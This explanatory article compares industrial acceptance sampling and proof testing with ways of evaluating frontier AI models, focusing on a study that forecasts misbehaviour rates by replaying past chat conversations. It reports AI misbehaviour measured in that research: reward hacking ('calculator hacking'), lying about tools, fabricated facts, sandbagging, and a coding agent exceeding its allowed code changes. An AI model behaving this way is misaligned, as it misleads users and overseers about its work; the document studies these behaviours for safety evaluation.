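# Testing Samples or Testing the Whole System: What Predicts How Frontier AI Models Behave in Use

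## What does it mean to test a sample, and what to test the whole system?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. They run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as well as agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Before a company releases such a model, evaluators want to know how it will behave once millions of people use it, and whether anyone could use it to do serious harm. They cannot try everything, so they have to choose what to test. In some tests they give the model a limited set of questions or tasks and infer from the results how it will behave on others. In other tests they run the complete product, with its tools and safeguards, through whole jobs, sometimes under harsher conditions than they expect in use. Engineers faced a similar choice with bullets, gas cylinders and rocket tanks long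 before AI models existed, and their work makes it easier to see what each approach assumes.

### Acceptance sampling and proof testing

Firing a bullet to test it uses it up, so a factory can't test every bullet it ships, but without any testing it may send duds into battle. The US military dealt with this problem in the Second World War by acceptance sampling, which the statisticians Dodge and Romig popularised. According to *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, part of a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an inspector tests items drawn at random from a batch, or "lot", and then accepts or rejects the entire lot. The main purpose is to make that decision, not to estimate the lot's quality.

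NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* works through a plan in which the inspector tests 52 items and accepts the lot if no more than 3 are defective. If a fraction *p* of a very large lot is defective, the chance of acceptance is

$$P_a=\sum_{d=0}^{c}\binom{n}{d}\,p^{d}(1-p)^{n-d}$$

with *n* = 52 and *c* = 3. A lot with 1% defective items passes with probability 0.998. At 5% the figure is 0.739, at 7% the decision is close to a coin toss, and at 10% the lot still gets through with probability 0.223. So the plan separates very good lots from very bad ones and does much less well in between. A designer who dislikes those odds can pick a quality that should nearly always pass and a quality that should nearly always fail, and then solve for the sample size and the permitted number of defects.

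This arithmetic works only if the items left in the box resemble the items the inspector took out. The standards body ASTM builds that assumption into its definition of an inspection lot as a collection of units "produced under conditions that are considered uniform".

Proof testing is a check on each item separately. An engineer loads the finished article beyond anything it should meet in service, though not so far as to damage a sound one. Under NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2022), the proof factor for a metal propellant tank is 1.05, so a tank with a maximum design pressure of 100 units has to hold 105. For launch vehicles the accepted practice also includes a separate test structure, identical to the one that will fly, which engineers take to the "ultimate" load. For metal that is 1.4 times the limit load, the highest load that they expect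 in service. They can then state a margin of safety:

$$\text{margin}=\frac{\text{allowable load}}{\text{limit load}\times\text{factor of safety}}-1$$

If the limit load is 100 units and the factor is 1.4, a part must bear 140 units. A part that can bear 168 units has a margin of 168/140 − 1, or 0.20. A margin of zero means the part just meets the requirement.

AFGROW's *Description of the Proof Test Method*, from a handbook on damage-tolerant design, explains why surviving a load of 105 units is evidence that a structure will survive 100. Metal structures fail from cracks, and a larger crack causes failure at a lower load. Any crack left after the test must therefore be too small to break the structure at 105 units, and it would have to grow even larger than that limit to break it at 100. Engineers can calculate how long the largest crack that could have survived the test would take to grow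 to a dangerous size.

The inference has limits within engineering too. In *Significant Issues in Proof Testing*, a report for NASA, Chell, McClung and colleagues (1994) point out that the overload may damage the part, so survival alone does not show that the part is fit for service. Engineers have to weigh the damage against what the test revealed. Parts made of tough, ductile metals can also pass with large defects, because these metals tolerate large cracks.

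One US regulation requires both methods for the same object, a non-refillable gas cylinder. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Specification 39 non-reusable (non-refillable) cylinders*, the manufacturer must proof test every cylinder, and the service pressure may not exceed 80% of the test pressure. Every cylinder on sale has therefore held at least 1.25 times its service pressure. The manufacturer must also burst one cylinder from the start of each lot and one from each 1,000 or fewer that follow. If any of these bursts below twice the test pressure, the whole lot fails. For a service pressure of 400 pounds per square inch, the proof test must reach at least 500 and the burst pressure must be at least 1,000. The lot also fails if a cylinder bursts at a weld, even if the pressure was high enough.

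Each test provides information that the other doesn't. The burst test would probably miss a single bad weld on the four-hundredth cylinder, because nobody bursts that cylinder, but the proof test might find it. The proof test doesn't show how far above 500 the cylinders would hold. Under the regulation, cylinders are "alike" if they belong to the same lot, which is made in one production shift of at most ten hours, with identical size, design, construction, material, heat treatment, finish and quality.

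### What changes when the item is an AI model

A trained model is a set of numbers in a file, so an evaluator can make an identical copy, attack it for a month, retrain it to misbehave and delete it without changing the copy that the company releases. This avoids a trade-off that spacecraft engineers face. When they test the hardware that will fly, they must stay below the load at which it yields, so, as NASA acknowledges, the test does not directly verify the structure's margins. To learn those margins, they need to test a second structure and trust that it matches the first.

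Two identical copies of a model can still answer the same question differently, because a model usually picks its words partly at random. Evaluators therefore often ask the same question many times. But the worry behind the ten-hour shift, that the untested item differs from the tested one, mostly goes away.

An evaluator does have to sample from everything that people will put into the model: questions, documents, tasks, tools, and the surroundings in which it works. Software engineers met this problem earlier. Electronic Design's *Testing Maps The Road To Confidence-From-Use* quotes the international software-testing standard ISO/IEC 29119, which holds that exhaustive testing is impossible and that "testing is a sampling activity". The problem is worse for a general-purpose model because its inputs have no natural boundary. People find new uses after release, firms connect the model to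 software that did not exist when the evaluators wrote their tests, and conversations go in directions that nobody listed.

The statistics used to test a lot of bullets also apply to an AI model. Suppose a developer draws 52 conversations at random from last month's traffic, has a new model answer them, and passes the model if no more than 3 replies are bad. If the model would answer 5% of all last month's conversations badly, it passes with probability 0.739, the same as a lot with 5% defective bullets. The formula needs only a random draw from a large population, such as last month's conversations. But it doesn't show how the model will handle next month's conversations, which is what the developer cares about. Some users also search for the rare phrasing that gets past the safeguards and then reuse it, so their conversations don't resemble a random draw.

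Proof testing transfers less well to AI models. Pressure is a single quantity, and more of it always strains a cylinder more. Engineers usually know what else makes a test harsher, too. They sometimes run a proof test cold, for example, because certain metals are more brittle at low temperatures, so the test reveals smaller cracks. A harder task, a longer conversation, a more insistent user, more powerful tools and a thousand repeated attempts all strain a model in some way, but there is no common unit for adding them up. Evaluators also cannot assume that a model that withstands an elaborate attack will withstand a simple one, because they have no equivalent of the theory of cracks to connect results at one level of strain to those at lower levels. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *Safety by Measurement*, a review of methods for AI safety evaluation, note that seemingly trivial changes in the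 format of a prompt can change a model's performance.

NASA's factors apply only where engineers have defined the service environment and the limit loads well, and the standard does not cover how to work out those loads. It is hard to see what an equivalent specification would contain for a model that anyone may use for anything. A developer could partly write one for a narrow product, such as a chatbot that handles refunds for one shop, so the engineering comparison works best for products of that kind.

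A metal cylinder holds 500 pounds per square inch whether or not an inspector is watching, but a model may be able to tell that it is being tested and could then behave differently. Researchers call this ability to recognize a test "evaluation awareness". Grey and Segerie discuss "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does worse than it can on a test of dangerous abilities.

### The terms evaluators use

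A *model* is the trained network alone. A *system* is the product that developers build around it. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI), lists typical parts of a system: a store of documents that the system searches for facts, filters on what goes in and comes out, tools, planning software, and in some products several agents that work together. A *harness* is the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions during a task. The same fault can look different in a model and in a system. A bare model that makes things up may invent a historical date, while a customer-service system built on the same model may invent a refund policy or pay out the wrong refund.

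*Capability* is what a system can do when someone prompts and equips it well and gives it reason to try. *Propensity* is how often it does something under given conditions. A model may be able to write a threatening letter but do so in only one conversation in ten million. A single success is enough to show that a capability exists, even if the circumstances were contrived. Propensity is measured as a rate, which can't be interpreted unless the evaluator states which users, tasks and tools it covers. Much confusion about AI tests comes from treating evidence about one as evidence about the other.

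The difference also affects how evaluators choose inputs. A *representative sample* is drawn at random from the use that the test is meant to describe, and it suits questions about rates. In *adversarial probing*, the evaluator searches for inputs, or for changes to the model, that make it fail or reveal a hidden ability. Failures found this way are not a random sample, so they can't be used on their own to estimate how often the model fails in use.

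*Elicitation* is the effort evaluators put into bringing out a model's best performance. Grey and Segerie describe several methods, including further training, software that helps the model plan and use tools, and "best-of-N" sampling, in which the evaluator collects many answers to the same question. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between the capability a test found and the capability more effort would have found. It exists because a test can prove that a model has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one, an asymmetry that Grey and Segerie treat as fundamental.

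A cylinder passes a proof test by withstanding the load, but a model passes a test for a dangerous capability by failing at the task, and an observer cannot always tell whether the task was beyond the model or the evaluators stopped too early. In AI evaluation, a *margin* is the distance that an evaluator requires between the measured capability and the level judged dangerous. Margins are relevant to the thresholds in AI companies' safety policies. An engineer calculates the allowable load from the properties of materials that laboratories have characterised over decades. An evaluator's measurement is only a lower bound on the model's capability, so part of any margin has to cover any capability that the tests failed to elicit.

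### Four combinations

An evaluator has to decide how much of the product to test and how hard to push it. These are separate decisions, so there are four combinations. The table gives a current practice for each, drawing partly on *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on emerging practice from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers.

| | Ordinary conditions | Worst-case conditions |
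|---|---|---|
| **Sample of inputs or tasks** | Developers give a new model and an older one the same biology benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) with the same style of prompting, and compare the scores: a "relative capability assessment" in the terms of the Frontier Model Forum. | Testers attack the model with prompts designed to draw out harmful behaviour ("red teaming"), or train a copy further to bring out what prompting does not: techniques that Grey and Segerie review. | 
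| **Whole system** | Evaluators reach a medical documentation system as its users would, with its filters, memory and tools in place, and give it realistic clinical material: the approach that Singapore AISI recommends. | Novices work through a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, with and without the model, and evaluators compare their success: a "threat simulation assessment" in the terms of the Frontier Model Forum. |

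The benchmark comparison fits its cell only loosely. Its conditions are ordinary in that nobody pushes the model to its limit, but experts wrote or chose the questions rather than drawing them at random from real use. A random draw of recorded conversations would fit better. The benchmark comparison's conclusion is also relative. If the new model scores consistently lower than a model the developer already judged safe enough to release, the developer infers that the new one is safe enough too.

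"Whole system" is also ambiguous, because evaluators include different parts of the system. The threat simulation includes people and a long chain of steps, but evaluators usually run it to estimate the risk *before* safeguards, so they may leave out the product's filters. The test of the medical system includes the filters. Two reports could therefore both describe an end-to-end test but have examined quite different things.

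Many tests fall between the cells. The Frontier Model Forum describes "bottleneck assessments", in which evaluators test one skill that experts think stands between an attacker and serious harm, such as coaching a novice through laboratory work. It acknowledges that no precise line separates these from threat simulations. Singapore AISI wants evaluators to include malicious inputs alongside realistic ones, because a deployed system will receive both. Ordinary conditions naturally suit tests of propensity, and worst-case conditions suit tests of capability, but evaluators can also measure propensity under heavy pressure, for instance by giving an agent a task that it cannot finish honestly and counting how often it cheats.

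Each of these tests takes time and money, and a company about to release a model wants several forecasts from them: how often the model will give bad answers next month, whether a skilled attacker will get past its safeguards, whether an agent will finish the work a customer gives it, and whether a novice could use the model to build a weapon. One kind of test is unlikely to provide all of these forecasts. A test's *predictive validity* is how well its result forecasts a later outcome that is measured independently of the test. It can be high for one outcome and close to zero for another, so we need to examine the evidence for which kind of test forecasts which outcome.

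## Can a sample of past conversations predict how often a new model will misbehave?

A company that already runs a chatbot has millions of recorded conversations it can use as realistic tests for its next model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a June 2026 paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, reports how well a sample of these conversations forecasts the next model's behaviour. The team had a newer model write the next reply in conversations people had held with an older model, then counted the bad replies. A developer who tests a model on 52 conversations from last month's traffic does the same thing on a tiny scale. The OpenAI team also checked, after release, whether the old conversations had been a good guide to the new ones.

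### How Deployment Simulation works

Suppose people are using GPT-5.2 and OpenAI is about to release GPT-5.4. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent GPT-5.2 conversations. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, which they call a "prefix", and discard the rest. For example, a prefix might contain a question about a lease, the answer and a follow-up question. GPT-5.4 then writes the next reply, in software that imitates the real product.

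Next, an automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking. The researchers add any important ones to their list and write instructions for a grader, another AI model that decides whether a reply shows a particular behaviour. They then freeze the instructions and run the graders. The share of replies that the graders flag is the forecast. Once GPT-5.4 is in use, the researchers run the same graders on its real conversations and check whether their list missed an important kind of misbehaviour, whether each known kind rose or fell as forecast, and how close the forecast rates were to the actual ones.

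Here, *r*(5.4→5.2) is the rate of a behaviour when GPT-5.4 answers prefixes from GPT-5.2's traffic, and *r*(5.4) is the rate when GPT-5.4 is in real use. The method uses the first rate as an estimate of the second.

Researchers don't have to write new questions for each type of failure, and because the prefixes come from real users, they give the model few clues that it is being tested. But the model writes only one reply to each prefix, so the simulation can't show how a user would react or how the conversation would continue. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates.

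### What the team forecast, and when

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with roughly 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. All four were "Thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. The team made 60 forecasts, covering 20 categories for each of the last three releases. Eleven categories cover harmful content and sensitive conversations, such as harassment, extremism and encouraging a user to depend on the model emotionally. Most of the other nine cover dishonest conduct, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to be working in the background.

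The conversations came only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues left out temporary chats, employees' chats, the version of ChatGPT sold to large organisations, software that other firms build on OpenAI's models, the coding agent Codex, and every conversation with an attached file. The sample was random, but it was drawn only from ordinary consumer chat. A model could often misread contracts uploaded by law firms without affecting any of these rates.

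GPT-5 Thinking graded the conversations from before and after release. Using the same grader for both makes the comparison fairer, but a forecast can still look accurate when both counts are wrong. If GPT-5 Thinking misses a certain kind of deception in the simulation, it will probably miss the same kind in real use. For the categories about dishonesty, it also read the tested model's written reasoning, which helps only if that reasoning reveals what the model is doing.

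The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, since both models were already in use. For GPT-5.4, the team filed hypotheses and a first set of forecasts on a public registry in early March 2026, by its own account before the release. After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the following day, so the new forecasts were still blind to the results. The team later corrected two mistakes in its comparisons, and both corrections made its own method look worse.

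### Random conversations against known failures

OpenAI already had a test for harmful content, called Challenging Prompts, which consists of real conversations chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave. Both tests use real conversations, but researchers select them differently. A score on Challenging Prompts is far from a real-world rate. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe replies to 21% of the harassment prompts, while the graders found harassment in about 0.06% of its replies in real use. OpenAI warns in the model's safety report, *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), that these error rates do not represent average traffic.

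A developer might still hope that a worse score means worse behavior in real use. Williams and colleagues checked this in nine categories over three releases, for a total of 27 changes. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment Simulation predicted the right direction for 12 of those 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts for 7 (54%), which is about what chance would give.

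The gap is smaller than it looks, because three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts concern extremism. Every model scored perfectly on those prompts, so the test could not predict a direction, and the researchers counted a tie as a miss. Without extremism, the simulation is right in 9 out of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7 out of 10. If we include the small changes as well, the results are 20 out of 27 and 16 out of 27. The counts are small and come from three successive models by one company, so they favour random conversations but don't show how large the advantage is.

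The other wrong predictions show how testing on known failures can mislead. On Challenging Prompts, the share of unsafe replies about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% for GPT-5 to 4.1% for GPT-5.1, but in real use the rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies. Challenging Prompts contains the situations in which older models went wrong, and these may be a small part of what people now ask. Like Challenging Prompts, the simulation wrongly predicted a fall in disallowed sexual content from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2. The real rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 replies.

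The team also turned the Challenging Prompts scores into forecasts of real rates. For each category, it fitted a line relating the logarithm of the test score to the logarithm of the real rate for three earlier models, then used that line to predict GPT-5.4's rate. The simulation did better in 6 of the 9 categories. The largest relative difference was for non-violent wrongdoing, such as help with fraud. GPT-5.4 had given no unsafe replies to those prompts, so the line gave a rate of 0.7 per 100,000. The simulation gave 12.0, and the real rate was 11.4. However, three points are very few for fitting a line, and a better conversion method might have narrowed the gap.

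### How close were the rates?

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's summary of the research, reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7 per 100,000. Across all 60 forecasts, the correlation between forecast and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

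That correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some of these behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, and a forecaster who knows only which are common will score well. The correlation calculated from the published rates for GPT-5.4's 20 categories is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that reuses GPT-5.2's rates.

Williams and colleagues' main hypothesis was that the simulation would beat the assumption that nothing will change, which is a harder test. The results do not support this hypothesis. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The *p*-value was 0.66, meaning that if neither method were better, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two-thirds of the time.

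The result depends on how the team scored the forecasts. For each category it used the binomial negative log-likelihood, a measure of how improbable the forecast made the actual count:

$$\text{NLL}=-\left[K\log p+(N-K)\log(1-p)\right]$$

Here *p* is the forecast rate, *N* is the number of real replies, and *K* is the number of those replies that the graders flagged. The team divided the result by *N* and averaged it over the categories. A lower score is better, and errors on common behaviours usually affect it more than errors on rare ones. The table below shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, with rates per 100,000 replies. The last two columns give the factor by which each method's forecast was wrong.

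| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | Error of the simulation | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
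| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 20.7 | 3.2 |

The simulation predicted the rate of lying about tools to within 5% of the true value, even though the rate more than tripled between the two models. But it lost about as much on fabricated facts as it gained on lying about tools. It would come out ahead on average if we dropped fabricated facts, and fall much further behind if we dropped lying about tools. A result that depends on one or two categories out of 20 is weak evidence either way. The team also registered its hypotheses to keep itself from dropping a category after seeing the results.

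Williams and colleagues attribute the overall result to the many rates that hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and to a constant bias in the simulation. The simulation had a smaller factor of error than the assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. OpenAI argues that large changes matter most for deciding whether to release a model, which seems right, but nobody knows before release which categories will change that much. The comparison in those 11 categories also favors the simulation, because the assumption of no change is always wrong there by a factor of at least 1.5.

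The bias is clear for harassment, where the forecasts for the three releases were 38.6, 29.2 and 36.5, and the observed rates were 70.4, 56.0 and 63.4, each a little under twice the forecast. A bias this steady has little effect on forecasts of whether a rate will rise or fall, because the researchers make those by comparing simulated rates for the old and new models, and both are too low by a similar factor. It also suggests that a developer could use the errors from earlier releases to correct some forecasts.

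How much the method beats Challenging Prompts depends on which version of the forecasts we use. The registration history gives three sets of results for GPT-5.4:

| Stage | Against no change | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First forecasts, early March | better in 11 of 20, *p* = 0.64 | better in 7 of 9, *p* = 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts, 20 April | better in 12 of 20, *p* = 0.20 | better in 8 of 9, *p* = 0.006 |
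| After the corrections | better in 11 of 20, *p* = 0.66 | better in 6 of 9, *p* = 0.047 |

The forecasts the team had ready at release do not reach the usual 0.05 significance level in either comparison. The corrected forecasts in the last row do reach it against Challenging Prompts, but the team made the corrections after seeing the outcomes and says the result should not count as confirmatory.

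Reports of the study have tended to leave out how the simulation compared with assuming no change. The Decoder's news article *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives the 92% and 54% figures but not that the main hypothesis failed. OpenAI's own summary mentions the comparison only for the categories with large changes, where the simulation predicted better.

### Calculator hacking

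The largest prediction error involved a behaviour that first appeared in GPT-5.1, in which the model would use its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. The researchers call this "calculator hacking" and class it as reward hacking, in which a model learns a trick that earns credit in training without doing what its trainers wanted.

Williams and colleagues measure the error of a forecast *f* against an observed rate *o* as

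$$\text{error}=\max\left(\frac{f}{o},\frac{o}{f}\right)$$

A forecast that is half the true rate and one that is double it both have an error of 2. For calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, the forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies and the observed rate was 35.2. The larger of the two ratios is 35.2/1.7, or about 21. In a million replies, the forecast would lead us to expect 17 cases, and there would be about 352. (The formula breaks down if either rate is zero, so the researchers add half a case to every count. A search of 100,000 replies that finds nothing then gives a rate of about 0.5 per 100,000.)

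GPT-5.2 had done this 11.0 times per 100,000 replies, so the forecast implied that OpenAI had nearly fixed the problem. In fact, the rate had more than tripled. A developer who relied on the forecast would have been worse off than one who assumed no change. The researchers accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

The harm from a wrong forecast also depends on how many cases it missed. The forecast for fabricated facts was off by a factor of only 2.5, but it missed about 195 cases per 100,000 replies, while the forecast for calculator hacking missed about 34. Williams and colleagues prefer ratios because they care most about whether a forecast changes the expected scale of a problem, but the number of cases matters more to users who receive made-up facts.

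Calculator hacking is also the method's main success at finding a new kind of misbehaviour. It was the only significant new kind that the researchers know of in ChatGPT traffic over the whole period, and their automated audit detected it in a simulation of GPT-5.1. They conclude that they would have caught it before release, although they already knew about it when they ran the audit.

The researchers had predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misalignment at a rate of about 0.003% or more, and their audit of its real conversations found none. The threshold calculation assumes that the audit finds every new kind with at least 10 examples among the 700,000 conversations. The evidence for this assumption, which the researchers describe as limited, is the discovery of one fairly common behaviour.

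### Why the worst forecasts went wrong

A forecast can fail because people talk to the new model about different things, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the product faithfully. The researchers separated the two by having GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from its own traffic after release. The traffic is then right by construction, so any remaining difference between the simulated rate and the real one must come from the test environment. In the notation from earlier:

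$$\frac{r(5.4)}{r(5.4\to5.2)}=\frac{r(5.4)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4\to5.2)}$$

The left side is the forecast's total error. The first factor on the right is the part due to the environment, and the second is the part due to changed traffic. The two sometimes partly cancel, because one can be above 1 while the other is below it.

Williams and colleagues found that with a perfect environment their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking the whole error was a factor of about 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8. They suspect the main cause was that they had run the model through different software from what serves ChatGPT, which they have since fixed. Tools are also a problem, because a web search returns different results from one month to the next, and a model can only misuse a browser in the simulation if the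 simulated browser works much as the real one does.

This is good news for the method, because a developer can improve its own software more easily than it can foresee what people will type. But the split comes from one release in a series of similar models. If a new model had powerful new tools, or people began to trust it with different work, the part due to traffic could be much larger. The researchers warn that their results are not evidence that the method would work after such a sudden change.

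Rates also change while the model stays the same. In the median category, they varied more from week to week within one model than from one model to the next, although the most variable categories showed the reverse. OpenAI changed the models' standing instructions during these periods, which may explain some of the variation. Williams and colleagues drew prefixes from long periods to get broad coverage, but they now think the most recent conversations might have worked better.

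OpenAI uses the estimates cautiously. It says that in assessing GPT-5.4 it used them mainly to detect any large deterioration, which it would have investigated further. Its pre-release estimate for harassment works out to about 47 cases per 100,000 replies. OpenAI expected fewer in actual use because the simulation left out the product's other safeguards. The graders later found 63.4, though the two figures may not measure exactly the same thing.

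OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) calls the method "still experimental" and acknowledges that its estimates are sometimes significantly biased. For example, the simulation suggested that GPT-5.5 would fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4, but OpenAI suspected that its software for removing personal details from conversations was causing false alarms. OpenAI has kept the method and included forecasts from both ChatGPT and internal traffic in its system card for GPT-5.6.

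### Coding agents and simulated tools

Replaying a chat is fairly simple, because most of what the model needs is in the conversation. But a coding agent may call tools hundreds of times in one task to read files, change them and send requests over a network, and a researcher can rarely restore all the files and network services to their original state for a replay. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would be dangerous, because it could delete files or leak data during the test.

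Williams and colleagues had a second AI model play the part of the tools. When the agent issues a command, this simulator makes up what the real tool would have returned. They gave it four aids:

- the record of the original task, so that an identical command gets an identical result
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it can actually run commands
- a database of past commands and responses
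- access to network services that lets it read but not change anything

They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. To see how realistic the results were, they showed a judge model a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked it to pick the real one. Without the aids, the judge picked the simulated continuation 11.6% of the time. With all four aids, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

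A judge can't tell replayed runs from real ones, which is encouraging, but the agent could still misbehave more often in one than in the other, because a small difference in a tool's response could alter a rare behaviour without looking odd. OpenAI's more relevant check was to replay GPT-5.4's own tasks with GPT-5.4 and compare the rates of misbehaviour with the real ones. OpenAI reports that they agreed "just about, within error bars". This tests only the environment, because the model and the tasks were unchanged. The study also forecasts GPT-5.5's behaviour as a coding agent but doesn't compare the forecasts with what GPT-5.5 went on to do, so there is much less evidence for forecasts about new agents than for forecasts about chat.

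The forecasts were still useful for finding specific faults. OpenAI replayed tasks from GPT-5.4 and an unfinished version of GPT-5.5, and estimated that GPT-5.5 would misbehave slightly more often in several categories, almost always in minor ways. On a severity scale from 0 to 4, both models reached level 3 in 0.01% of cases and neither reached level 4. The researchers grouped the flagged cases and found that GPT-5.5 more often treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on which code it could change, and acted when the user had only asked a question.

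### Can outsiders do this with public conversations?

Independent researchers don't have access to OpenAI's traffic, so they need another source of conversations. WildChat is a public collection of about a million conversations, recorded between April 2023 and May 2024 from people who got free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to share what they wrote. Williams and colleagues drew 100,000 of them at random and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply. Their predictions of how often the models would misbehave were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's own recent traffic. They also used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, and were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

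In a companion study from the same team, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the check to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. Predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.65 on a logarithmic scale. They call the predictions surprisingly accurate, and a weaker result would have been unsurprising given that the conversations were two to three years old. But the range of error is wide, since the real rate was within a factor of about 11 for 95% of the predictions. If the forecast was 10 cases per 100,000, the real rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 110. The predictions can separate a common failure from a very rare one, but they are too imprecise to show whether a failure has become twice as common.

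WildChat can still reveal faults specific to a new model. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on these old conversations at about the same rate as in real use, even though the models in the original chats had not introduced the habit. The prefixes only had to include situations where it could occur.

The predictions were worst for behaviour connected with tools and longer tasks. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors in these six categories, which include lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished work, were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. WildChat conversations give a model few opportunities for these failures. About two thirds of those sampled had only one or two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

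Outsiders also usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which the graders use to judge dishonesty. When the researchers withheld this reasoning from the graders, the average error in the categories about misalignment rose only from 3.6 to 4.0. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled. That makes sense, because a grader can hardly tell that a model hid its doubts without seeing its reasoning.

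Public conversations also allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll sampled replies from 15 models by four developers to 10,000 WildChat prompts and had GPT-5.4 judge whether anything was wrong with each reply. Eleven of the models also had results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents long scenarios to draw out serious misconduct, and the two rankings almost matched, with a rank correlation of 0.97. This could mean that everyday faults predict serious ones, or that everyday faults also drive the Petri scores, and the researchers say they can't tell which. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge produced almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

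### What the rates leave out

OpenAI developed this method, chose the categories, supplied the graders and checked the results against data that nobody else can see. The public registration and the corrections that went against the team are reasons to take the study seriously, but they don't replace an independent test. The evidence so far includes no other developer's traffic. Outsiders can repeat the simulation using the WildChat studies, but only OpenAI knows the true rates.

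OpenAI doesn't expect the simulation to measure anything rarer than about one message in 200,000. The rates also describe only propensity, not capability. Between two releases, a model could become much better at helping someone design a pathogen, but the rates would not change if almost nobody in the sample asked for such help.

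## Can a subset of tasks stand in for the full range of tasks?

When OpenAI samples last month's ChatGPT conversations, the sample represents a definite body of traffic, but benchmark tasks usually aren't sampled from such traffic. SWE-bench Verified, for example, is a set of 500 real bug reports from the code-sharing site GitHub, and an AI agent has to change each project's code so that its tests pass. Suppose an agent solves 80 of 100 tasks drawn at random from the set. Sampling theory is enough to estimate that it would solve about 400 of the 500. Predicting that it would also do well on other benchmarks relies on how earlier models' scores have correlated across benchmarks, and predicting that it could be trusted to fix bugs at a bank requires evidence about work that may not appear in any benchmark.

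### From some of the tasks to all of them

If an agent passes a fraction *p* of *n* randomly drawn tasks, the standard error of its score is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a score of 80% on 100 tasks, the standard error is 4 percentage points. The range within two standard errors of the score is 72% to 88%, and a range calculated this way contains the true rate in about 95% of samples. For a score of 80% on 1,000 tasks, the standard error is 1.3 points and the range is roughly 77.5% to 82.5%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

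Those ranges are for scores on an endless supply of similar tasks. An evaluator who only wants the score on a fixed list of *N* tasks can multiply the standard error by √((*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1)), because the sample of *n* tasks already covers part of the list. For 100 tasks out of 500, the error falls from 4 points to 3.6. It reaches zero when the agent has attempted all 500, but only for the score on those 500 bug reports. As an estimate for other bug reports, the score still has a standard error of 1.8 points. That figure assumes the 500 tasks were drawn at random, but people picked them by checking them for quality.

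Comparing two agents is easier if both attempt the same tasks, because the evaluator can ignore every task on which they agree. Suppose that out of 500 tasks one agent solves 20 that the other misses, and misses 12 that the other solves. Its lead of 8 tasks, or 1.6 percentage points, has a standard error of about 1.1 points, which is too large to be confident that it is the better agent. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) applies this kind of paired comparison to 254 public submissions to SWE-bench. The top agents mostly solve the same tasks, and they differ on too few to separate neighbours in the ranking.

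### Choosing the most informative tasks

A random sample includes many tasks that every agent solves or every agent fails, which don't help to tell the agents apart. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for educational tests, offers a way to find the tasks that do. In its two-parameter form, the probability that a model passes a task is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha\theta-\beta)}}$$

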